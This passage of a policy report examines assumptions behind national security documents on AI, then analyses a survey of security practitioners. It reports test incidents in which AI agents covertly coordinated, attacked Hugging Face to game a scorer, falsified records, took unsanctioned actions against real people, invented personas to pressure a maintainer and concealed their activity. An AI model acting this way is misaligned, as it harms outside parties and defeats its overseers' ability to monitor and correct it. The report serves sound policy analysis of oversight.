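The Pentagon's rule that a person must approve AI-made changes to critical code only helps if that person notices the flaws in them. Most of the documents discussed so far depend on similar assumptions about the technology, which their writers could seldom test. Five of these assumptions recur, and there is now decent evidence about each. Much of that evidence dates from the second half of 2026, so it matters when each document came out.

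| Assumption | A document that relies on it | Could its writers have known about the incidents of July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI is remote | JASON's study, 2017 | No |
| AI only magnifies what hostile people do | House Intelligence Committee's review, August 2026 | Yes |
| Human supervision keeps systems in check | Trump's memorandum, June 2026 | No, by about a month |
| Loss of control requires superintelligence | The White House science council's report, 2016 | No |
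| Training compute is a good measure of danger | Gladstone's plan, 2024 | No |

### How far off is general-purpose AI?

In 2017 JASON saw no signs of a revolution in AGI, a fair reading of the systems of the time. The best recent case for patience about AGI comes from Bengio and colleagues, who found in February 2026 that AI agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. These weaknesses would make them poorly suited to military work such as supply planning.

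METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how fast this weakness is shrinking. Its staff time people on a large set of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and work out the task length at which the model reaches a set success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. They call this length the model's time horizon. Bengio and colleagues reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

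METR updated its results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months.

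A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year (2 to the power of 12/7). If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold, so a one-week horizon would become ten weeks.

A system with a one-week horizon may still fail often at week-long jobs, though. Suppose the figure uses the 50 per cent standard, and the army gives its supply system four week-long jobs, each of which depends on the one before. If nobody checks the work in between, the chance that all four are done correctly is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent.

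The choice of tasks matters even more. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and most of METR's original tasks were of that kind. For the update, METR added tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The sceptic Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results did not surprise him.

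Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest case against the whole approach. He compares the benchmark with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work, and finds that the real tasks AI can handle are far shorter than the benchmark suggests. He writes that the length of the tasks AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He admits one gap in his argument, that Anthropic has not released data of the same quality.

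*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports the conclusions of METR researchers who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw some of its data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR concedes that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment.

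Naam and METR may both be right, because a model can improve quickly at checkable tasks while its usefulness in messy work improves slowly. "Remote" is therefore wrong for AI that does checkable work, but still defensible for AI that matches people's judgement. This should give a defence department little comfort, because hacking is checkable work in which a break-in either succeeds or fails.

### Government tests and a senator's story

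The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack by using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The model gets a goal, such as finding protected data, and works towards it alone over many steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations. AISI took this as a sign that recent gains in hacking ability were not limited to one company's models.

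AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's memorandum put in charge of voluntary testing. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American agents to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. This is useful evidence about how easily an enemy could hijack an agent, but we can learn little from it about what an agent does when nobody is trying to hijack it.

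It is unclear whether CAISI will keep publishing reports. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that the government body that vets such models, presumably CAISI, had recently been told to stop publishing its reports.

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, had told him this. No agency has described this government test. The NSA declined to comment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

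There are good reasons not to take the sentence literally. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) reports that an unnamed American official confirmed Mythos had found weaknesses within hours, but said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later said he should have added caveats and that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* adds that this was an internal exercise and that nobody had broken in from outside.

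More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also doubted that Mythos was exceptional, writing that it was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They were asking the administration to lift its restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models, not responding to Warner. If they are right, Warner's story is more worrying in one way, because other models could do much the same.

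Outsiders can't judge the test without knowing how many systems were involved, how much humans helped, or what "broke into" means. Even taken literally, the claim would be evidence about capability and misuse, because American testers apparently pointed Mythos at American networks and it looked for weaknesses, as they wanted.

### The attack nobody ordered

The House Intelligence Committee's review attributed every AI danger it discussed to a hostile person or state. RAND's 2024 study of six hazards had earlier described AI mainly as an amplifier of existing dangers, a softer version of the same view.

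A lot of evidence supports these assumptions. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes a cyberattack in which hackers used Anthropic's AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was very likely responsible. The assumption that a person was behind every AI-assisted attack was correct for years.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using agents that were supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

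METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

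No person told the agents to do this. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway, partly because they expected the results to help the group and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ruined their own chances of passing to get information for the others. The agents believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the effort was also pointless.

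Malice played little part in it. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the findings, writes that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. AI safety researchers expect such harm to happen this way. The army's supply system also acted without malice towards its officers, who were hindering its efforts to keep recorded shortages low.

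The investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from their text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had so much material that they used AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the reading. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their scope. The findings on agents' motives also depend on those agents' written reasoning, which may not be a complete account of why a model acts.

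Defenders of the old view can reply that people created the conditions for the attack. OpenAI chose a hacking test, gave its agents impossible tasks and ran them with reduced safeguards. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. All of this may be true, and it makes the event a poor guide to how ChatGPT behaves in an office. But OpenAI was careless rather than hostile, and an intelligence agency looking for an enemy behind the attack would have found a company testing its own product.

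### Ten runs out of 122

AISI had a similar experience two weeks later, which its *Incident Report* describes in unusual detail. The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were switched off. Testers commonly do this to find out the most a model can do.

In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

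The figures by model work out as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not independent, so they do not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves a fifth of the time on a hard task. One agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Nine runs that influenced each other are much weaker evidence than nine separate ones, and AISI says the behaviour came mainly from a single line of activity by one agent.

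The institute's own mistakes also contributed. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. Some agents exceeded them even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The agents had no instructions for or against deceiving anyone. AISI admits in its technical report, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it is unclear whether the agent knew its targets were real. Mistaking real targets for an exercise would not make a system much safer for the people affected.

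Besides these two cases, Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar episode in early August. A second testing body also reported new incidents on the day AISI published its findings, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

So AI does magnify what hostile people do, but it is wrong to say that it does only that. RAND and the March 2026 threat assessment could not have taken this into account. The House committee could have, because OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on 21 July, almost six weeks before the committee published. The full reports came out only five days before publication, too late for a rewrite, but the committee had time to add a paragraph after OpenAI's admission.

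### Will the supervisor notice?

Trump's memorandum of June 2026 and the British and NATO policies all assume that someone will see a problem in time and be able to act on it.

AISI's incident is the best evidence for this view, because ordinary good habits worked against a frontier model. The institute's staff began investigating a security alert within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. Before that, the volunteer who maintained the software project had refused the malicious code, despite the invented people. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure environment built for that purpose.

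But these people were suspicious and had time to think. Supervisors of a system that usually works are in a different position. Psychologists have studied their tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is called automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some people a computer aid for a simulated flight task and gave others none. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when correct instruments contradicted it. They did worse at monitoring than the people without the aid.

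Time pressure makes human oversight even harder. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado as a hostile missile. The system had what policy documents would call a human in the loop, but the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. In late May, an internal team saw such messages and unauthorised internet access. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not understand what the messages meant, and OpenAI restarted its cyber tests a few days later. The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the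 intrusion.

Someone at OpenAI was watching, but what they saw did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. A policy requiring "appropriate human oversight" would not have fixed that unless it also specified who must tell whom.

The volume of messages and files was also a problem, because the agents sent 70,000 in about five days, or roughly ten a minute. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to read them, or nearly five working weeks. Wijk and colleagues also found falsified records of the agents' actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. These falsifications were small, obvious tests aimed at fooling the scorer. But the army's officers know their supply system mostly through its records, so a system that could alter those records would look obedient even when it wasn't.

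OpenAI now plans to spend much more computing power on AI that monitors its agents' reasoning. It is hard to see what else could keep up with the agents, but human supervisors will increasingly be supervising another AI system, with the same risk of trusting it too much.

The assumption that humans can supervise AI systems effectively holds only where the work is slow, the records are accurate and the supervisor can halt the system without asking permission. An officer approving next week's convoys could work under these conditions, but the crew of a missile battery usually doesn't.

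### A bad week or a permanent loss

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council described people losing control of their destiny to superintelligent machines. Gladstone's plan uses "loss of control" only for an AGI that no human effort can contain. Readers of either document could easily conclude that people will not lose control of any AI system until such machines exist.

It is sensible to reserve the term "loss of control" for severe cases, because officials will stop listening if it covers every misbehaving chatbot. Bengio and colleagues use it for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and a system would need several abilities at once to cause one. In the tests they reviewed, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers, a basic step toward keeping copies of themselves running. One model did copy code to new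 servers after researchers told it the code was its own, but only in a laboratory.

The cases from July belong much lower on the scale:

| Case | How long it went on | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on AISI's test range | 25 to 28 July | Staff stopped all runs within an hour of an alert |
| OpenAI's agents | 12 May to about 20 July, with the attack on Hugging Face from 10 to 13 July | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the main model |
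| A lasting loss of control | No known case | People could not end it |

In Stix and colleagues' terms, AISI's case was a deviation, which people can easily contain. OpenAI's was more serious, but still far from strict loss of control. If losing control means that people can't readily regain it, the attack on Hugging Face is a borderline case. OpenAI could stop its own machines once it understood what was happening, but it took about ten weeks to understand.

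The agents were nowhere near superintelligent. They misread how the test worked, got in each other's way and never found a general method of fooling the scorer. Together, though, they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues doubt a single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with far more time. This casts doubt on the assumption that the danger will come from one highly capable system. A government that waits for such a system might overlook a large group of less capable ones working together.

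This does not mean that a lasting loss of control is close. Breaking into a company's servers is much easier than keeping control of them once the owners know about the intrusion and want to end it. OpenAI's agents also depended on OpenAI. On 12 July, many of their runs ended at once, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and activity dropped sharply. The investigators do not know why the runs ended. The agents were trying to pass a test, so they had little reason to resist being shut down once it was over.

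One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". The claim that the incident was a major warning shot is well supported. Whether it will be the last depends on how fast agents get better at persisting and hiding, which nobody has measured well. The run of smaller incidents that summer suggests there may be plenty more warnings.

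Limited, recoverable losses of control don't require superintelligence. Whether a permanent one does is still an open question. Bengio and colleagues' February finding that existing systems could not cause a permanent loss of control still holds after the summer's events, because it concerned the severe kind. Governments can prepare for the limited kind without settling whether the permanent kind requires superintelligence. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* describes a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to keep the technical ability to turn off their advanced models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. These powers would be as useful against many unsophisticated agents as against one highly intelligent system.

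### Does more compute mean more danger?

Gladstone wanted to ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. Such a limit is attractive because officials can count chips but have no comparable way to measure dangerous intentions. Bengio and colleagues report that using more computing power in initial training continues to make models more capable, so the amount used still matters.

Much besides computing power affects AI progress. METR's researchers at Anthropic were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the doubling in the company's pace of progress. They attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though they were very uncertain about that figure. An official who judged progress by the growth in computing power alone would have expected the old pace and missed about half of the past year's improvement.

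Experts who follow the field closely also underestimated the acceleration. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders could not see part of the acceleration, because METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released.

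Chips still matter because Anthropic's researchers need a great deal of computing power to run the AI that helps them. A company's total supply of computing power may therefore still be a good clue to its pace, though the computing power used to train any single model is a worse one.

A model's scale is also a poor guide to how it behaves. OpenAI describes the unreleased model that drove the attack on Hugging Face as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Some of that gap may come from how many agents of each kind OpenAI was running, so this isn't a controlled comparison. OpenAI's explanation points mainly to a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, rather than to its scale. During that run, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment to cheat, and the training rewarded them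 for it. The agents behind the attack also used an enormous amount of computing power while working on their tasks, which a limit on training compute would not cover.

AISI's tests also show that models with the same training compute can differ in how dangerous they are. The institute tested the same models that customers use, but with the cyber filters switched off.

When Gladstone published in March 2024, it did expect regulators to revise the thresholds as methods improved. The Hugging Face case also shows an advantage of compute thresholds, which can apply during training rather than at release. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary checks of the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the attack, so a check tied to release would have come too late or not at all. A rule tied to training could have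 brought inspectors in before the agents sent their first message. Compute is a reasonable basis for choosing which models to inspect, but it doesn't predict what inspectors will find.

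## Surveys of national security practitioners

Anonymous surveys can reveal some views about AI that officials hold but their institutions do not publish. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey.

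IST modelled its survey on a decision the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942. He had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, then decide whether to go ahead. IST wanted to know how officials weigh the risk of losing control of AI against its benefits.

### Who answered, and how

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that IST sent 350 survey invitations through professional networks and let participants suggest other people. About 32 per cent of those invited completed the survey, 16 of them in interviews and the rest online. IST offered each participant $150 for answering more than 70 questions.

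Of the 111 respondents, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government. Their median service was ten years, and the longest was 42. They included retired generals and former under secretaries. Among those with government service, 47 per cent had worked at the Pentagon, 36 per cent at the State Department and 21 per cent in the intelligence agencies.

People could skip some questions or say they were unsure, so each percentage covers only those who gave a valid answer to that question. The optional sections on cybersecurity and nuclear weapons had 42 respondents each, and the one on chemical and biological weapons had 25.

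Forecasts needed more cleaning. For AGI, the team asked respondents for the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of its arrival. The dates should get later as the chance rises, but 19 people gave dates that did not. Two had reversed the order, so the team corrected their answers. For the other 17, it kept only the middle date.

### A one in three chance of what?

The team asked how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents said 10 per cent or more. Answers varied widely and clustered towards the high and low ends. The middle half ran from 15 to 75 per cent, which is from "very unlikely" to "likely" on the scale that American intelligence analysts use.

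The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) misstates this result as 33 per cent of respondents expecting the event. The 33 per cent is the median of the probabilities respondents gave, not the share who thought the event more likely than not. That share was between a quarter and a half, because a quarter of the answers were 75 per cent or higher and half were 33 per cent or lower.

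At the launch, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, according to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The median of one in three does not support her description.

The definition of the event is a bigger problem. The press release describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the full report omits the quoted words and does not reproduce the questionnaire. The report's looser wording would cover the copy of the army's supply system on the depot server, and perhaps even the milder cases that Stix and colleagues call deviation. It would also cover OpenAI's agents, which were already sending each other unauthorised messages in May, while the survey was open. Respondents would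 then have given a 33 per cent chance to something that was already happening, whereas the same figure would be an alarming forecast under the press release's wording.

The other answers fit the looser reading better. Most respondents thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, even though that question covered a much longer period. If they had a permanent loss of control in mind, many of them must have expected it to kill fewer than 10 million people. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that they were thinking of incidents people could usually recover from.

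Among those who answered the cybersecurity questions, 28 per cent were somewhat confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope, and nobody was highly confident. Nearly half said this depended entirely on how the system was built.

### Above whose limit?

Among respondents, 26 per cent put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people at 10 per cent or higher, and 40 per cent put it at 5 per cent or higher. But a majority put the chance of extinction over the next 50 years below 1 per cent.

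The team then asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 per cent, set the limit below 1 per cent. Another 12 per cent set it at 20 per cent or higher, which means at least 2 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill 10 million people. A further 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a limit.

IST compared these two answers and found that 61 per cent of respondents who gave both put the risk at or above the level they would accept.

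A retired colonel might put the chance of catastrophe at "1 to under 5 per cent" and the most she would accept at "below 1 per cent". IST would count her estimate as above her limit. By her own standards, the country is taking too much risk for the sake of AI leadership.

If a respondent chooses "1 to under 5 per cent" for both the risk and her limit, IST counts her as at her limit and includes her in the 61 per cent. But the range is wide enough that she might put the risk at 2 per cent and her limit at 4 per cent, in which case she finds the risk acceptable.

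Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions, and the published percentages work out as follows:

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

The majority therefore depends on nine people whose position is unclear, and on how the question was worded. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the limit in their text as the most risk a respondent would accept, but in one chart caption as a level that would be unacceptable. If respondents saw the second wording, the nine should be counted as over their limit.

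In the foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired general Jack Shanahan write that "a majority of respondents" were at or above their limit. That is true only of the 56 who answered, of whom 34 were at or above their limit. Those 34 make up 31 per cent of the full sample. If the other 55 had answered, the share could have been anywhere from 31 to 80 per cent.

Answers to another question suggest less alarm. Asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38 per cent wanted a balance, 32 per cent favoured safety and 29 per cent favoured speed. That is less support for safety than one might expect from people who mostly think the risk is already too high. Perhaps the 56 were more worried than everyone else, or some people chose a numerical limit without treating it as a rule for policy.

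### Misuse, AGI and red lines

Respondents ranked misuse by adversaries as the top threat from AI, and 72 per cent placed it among their top three. Automated disinformation came next with 51 per cent. Security flaws in AI systems tied for third at 39 per cent with people gradually ceding agency to AI, which is a slow form of loss of control.

Respondents' median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032, and 80 per cent expected it by 2035. IST defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median for the move to superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents said that would never happen. A few rejected the whole exercise, and one wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy".

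They agreed much more about what AI should not do:

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI does not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| AI does not start military actions that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous operational escalation | 65% |
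| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Some of these limits are stricter than Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and it exempts cyber weapons. Only 10 per cent of respondents would give priority to AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind of system that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted a Manhattan Project-style programme to build.

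The nuclear respondents worried most that people would act on bad advice from a machine, a concern RAND also raised in 2024. The near-unanimous nuclear rule does not resolve this concern. Their top risks were mistaken AI-assisted recommendations and automation bias under time pressure, and 62 per cent placed each in their top three. Half thought the risks of integrating current and near-term AI into nuclear command outweighed the benefits, and 21 per cent took a positive view.

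### The people who didn't answer

The sample probably leans towards people who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. IST recruited through its own networks, and 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials who dismiss the risk also had little reason to spend 40 minutes answering questions about it.

The effect of non-response is unknown but could be large. If all 111 respondents answered the question about control, about 97 of them gave a probability of 10 per cent or more. On the extreme assumption that none of the 239 other people invited would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be 28 per cent instead of 87. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, sensibly gives a number of people instead of a share.

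Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede most of this, writing that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue and that all respondents were based in the United States. They also kept the answer options in the same order for everyone, which may have favoured those near the top of a list. They defend the sample on the grounds that they sought relevant experience rather than representativeness. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, said at the launch event that her organisation had previously found this group very difficult to reach.

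This is a good defence of the survey as evidence about experienced people who follow AI, but it does not justify treating them as representative of the national security community, as IST often does. The foreword is also wrong to suggest that the sample size guarded against bias, because a thousand people from the same networks would have the same bias.

The Future of Life Institute's role also calls for some caution, because the institute wants a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's announcement, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), already stated that AI was advancing "faster than our ability to govern it". Funding could influence which questions a team asks and which answers it publicises, even though it doesn't change what a retired general believes. However, IST says its supporters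 do not determine its conclusions, and the authors published the figures that weaken their headline.

The survey also closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. Tkeshelashvili is sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the answers, and presents the results as a baseline.

### Researchers and other officials

AI researchers give similar dates for AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in October 2026. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. The total of 66 per cent by late 2031 compares with 63 per cent of IST's practitioners by 2032, though Cybernews asked about a broad range of intellectual tasks, which is an easier standard than all domains. Most of its respondents also saw the main risks in how people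 use AI and in its effects on society, so the focus on misuse is not limited to security practitioners.

Views on catastrophe are much harder to compare. An MIT-led study asked 272 experts in 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*. The experts answered in several rounds and saw anonymous feedback from the others between rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. This sounds far gloomier than IST's result, but the study also counted economic losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophes, and these might not involve any deaths.

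The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. One covered 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading venues, according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). Selecting people by their publications is a better method than asking one's contacts. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the median view in AI Impacts' research was "something like" a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone if people keep building it. His summary gave no date for this. Scher's organisation thinks that building superintelligence with current methods would end in catastrophe.

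| Respondents | Harm they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 111 practitioners (IST) | More than 10 million deaths caused by AI before 2050 | 26% put the chance at 10% or higher |
| 272 AI experts (MIT-led) | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm within five years | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| 103 AI researchers (Cybernews) | A major risk to humanity from self-improving AI within five years | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible |
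| AI researchers (AI Impacts, according to Scher) | AI kills everyone, no date given | Median of about 10% |

Practitioners seem to differ most from the people building AI on the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Most of IST's respondents put it below 1 per cent over 50 years. But Hubinger chose to speak publicly during a heated debate, so his estimate is weak evidence of what the average AI developer thinks.

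There is little evidence about other officials. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton surveyed 105 federal decision-makers in IT and cybersecurity in April 2026. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap* reports that 58 per cent said their agencies had deployed or were piloting AI agents, but only 28 per cent were highly confident that they could do so securely. Their main concern about deployment was protecting sensitive data, followed by preventing unauthorised actions by the agents. Booz Allen is a government contractor with a commercial interest in the subject, and it did not ask about catastrophe. Still, these officials are closer to daily operations than most of IST's respondents, and they also doubt that they can control AI agents.

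### Why are the published reports quieter?

IST's respondents and official documents differ little on misuse, which both the respondents and the House Intelligence Committee put first. They also differ little on extinction, which most official documents leave out and most respondents think very improbable. They differ more on loss of control. Most respondents saw at least a one in ten chance of it within a decade, but the House committee omits the subject, and the March 2026 threat assessment says only that humans must keep control of the machines.

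The survey may have reached different people from those who draft threat assessments. Only about 20 of the respondents had worked in the intelligence agencies, and people who follow AI policy closely may worry more than their colleagues who write the assessments. If so, the gap reflects a difference of opinion between two groups, and officials are not hiding anything.

A second explanation is that an institution's analysts have to agree on one word for the likelihood, which is difficult when their estimates run from 15 to 75 per cent. If they adopted the median of 33 per cent, they would have to write "unlikely" under the official scale, which many readers would take as reassurance. It is easier to write that machines "may" cause harm, as Gabbard did, or to say nothing.

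Officials may also worry about AI but oppose slowing it down. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes that any move to slow American companies could give China an advantage. An official who stresses the danger in public may appear to be arguing for a slowdown. IST promised its respondents confidentiality, so they did not have to worry about how their answers would look.

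IST's press release also contrasts strong anonymous support for mandatory regulation with the lack of broad public calls for it. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the 93 per cent who supported regulation were asked only about cyber risks, in an optional section, and just 26 per cent of them chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

Respondents also complained that the government has no process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign. Cybersecurity Dive's *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say* (2026) reports their related complaint that officials cannot check what AI companies say about their products. Agencies have less reason to include a danger in a report if they cannot verify it or recommend a response.

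IST could test some of these explanations by publishing the answers of current and former officials separately. If current officials are keeping quiet about their fears in public, their anonymous answers should look much like those of former officials. If they express less concern even anonymously, the published reports may reflect what they think.

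## How outside experts enter the reports

Officials who can't check a danger themselves have to rely on people who can. Most of the reports discussed so far drew on outside experts, who took part as contractors, commissioners, witnesses, borrowed staff, members of science panels or guests of an AI company. These routes differ in who sets the question, who chooses the experts and who can change the text.

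The question that outside experts are asked can matter more than which experts are chosen. If the army asked a panel of scientists whether its supply system delivers on time, the panel could truthfully say yes without ever looking at the copy of the system on the depot server.

### Science panels

According to SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, JASON's own steering committee chooses the 30 to 40 scientists, mostly university professors, who work together each summer. Nature's *JASON past, present and future* (2017) says that the Pentagon, by contrast, chooses its other scientific advisers itself, and that they often come from the defence industry.

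JASON has less say over what it studies. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* lists dozens of studies, and where it gives a study's origin, a government agency nearly always requested the work. An exception is a 2020 study that JASON initiated itself, on how universities could safely resume research during the pandemic. For the 2017 AI study, the Pentagon's research office wrote all four questions, and one of its officials, David Han, arranged the briefings.

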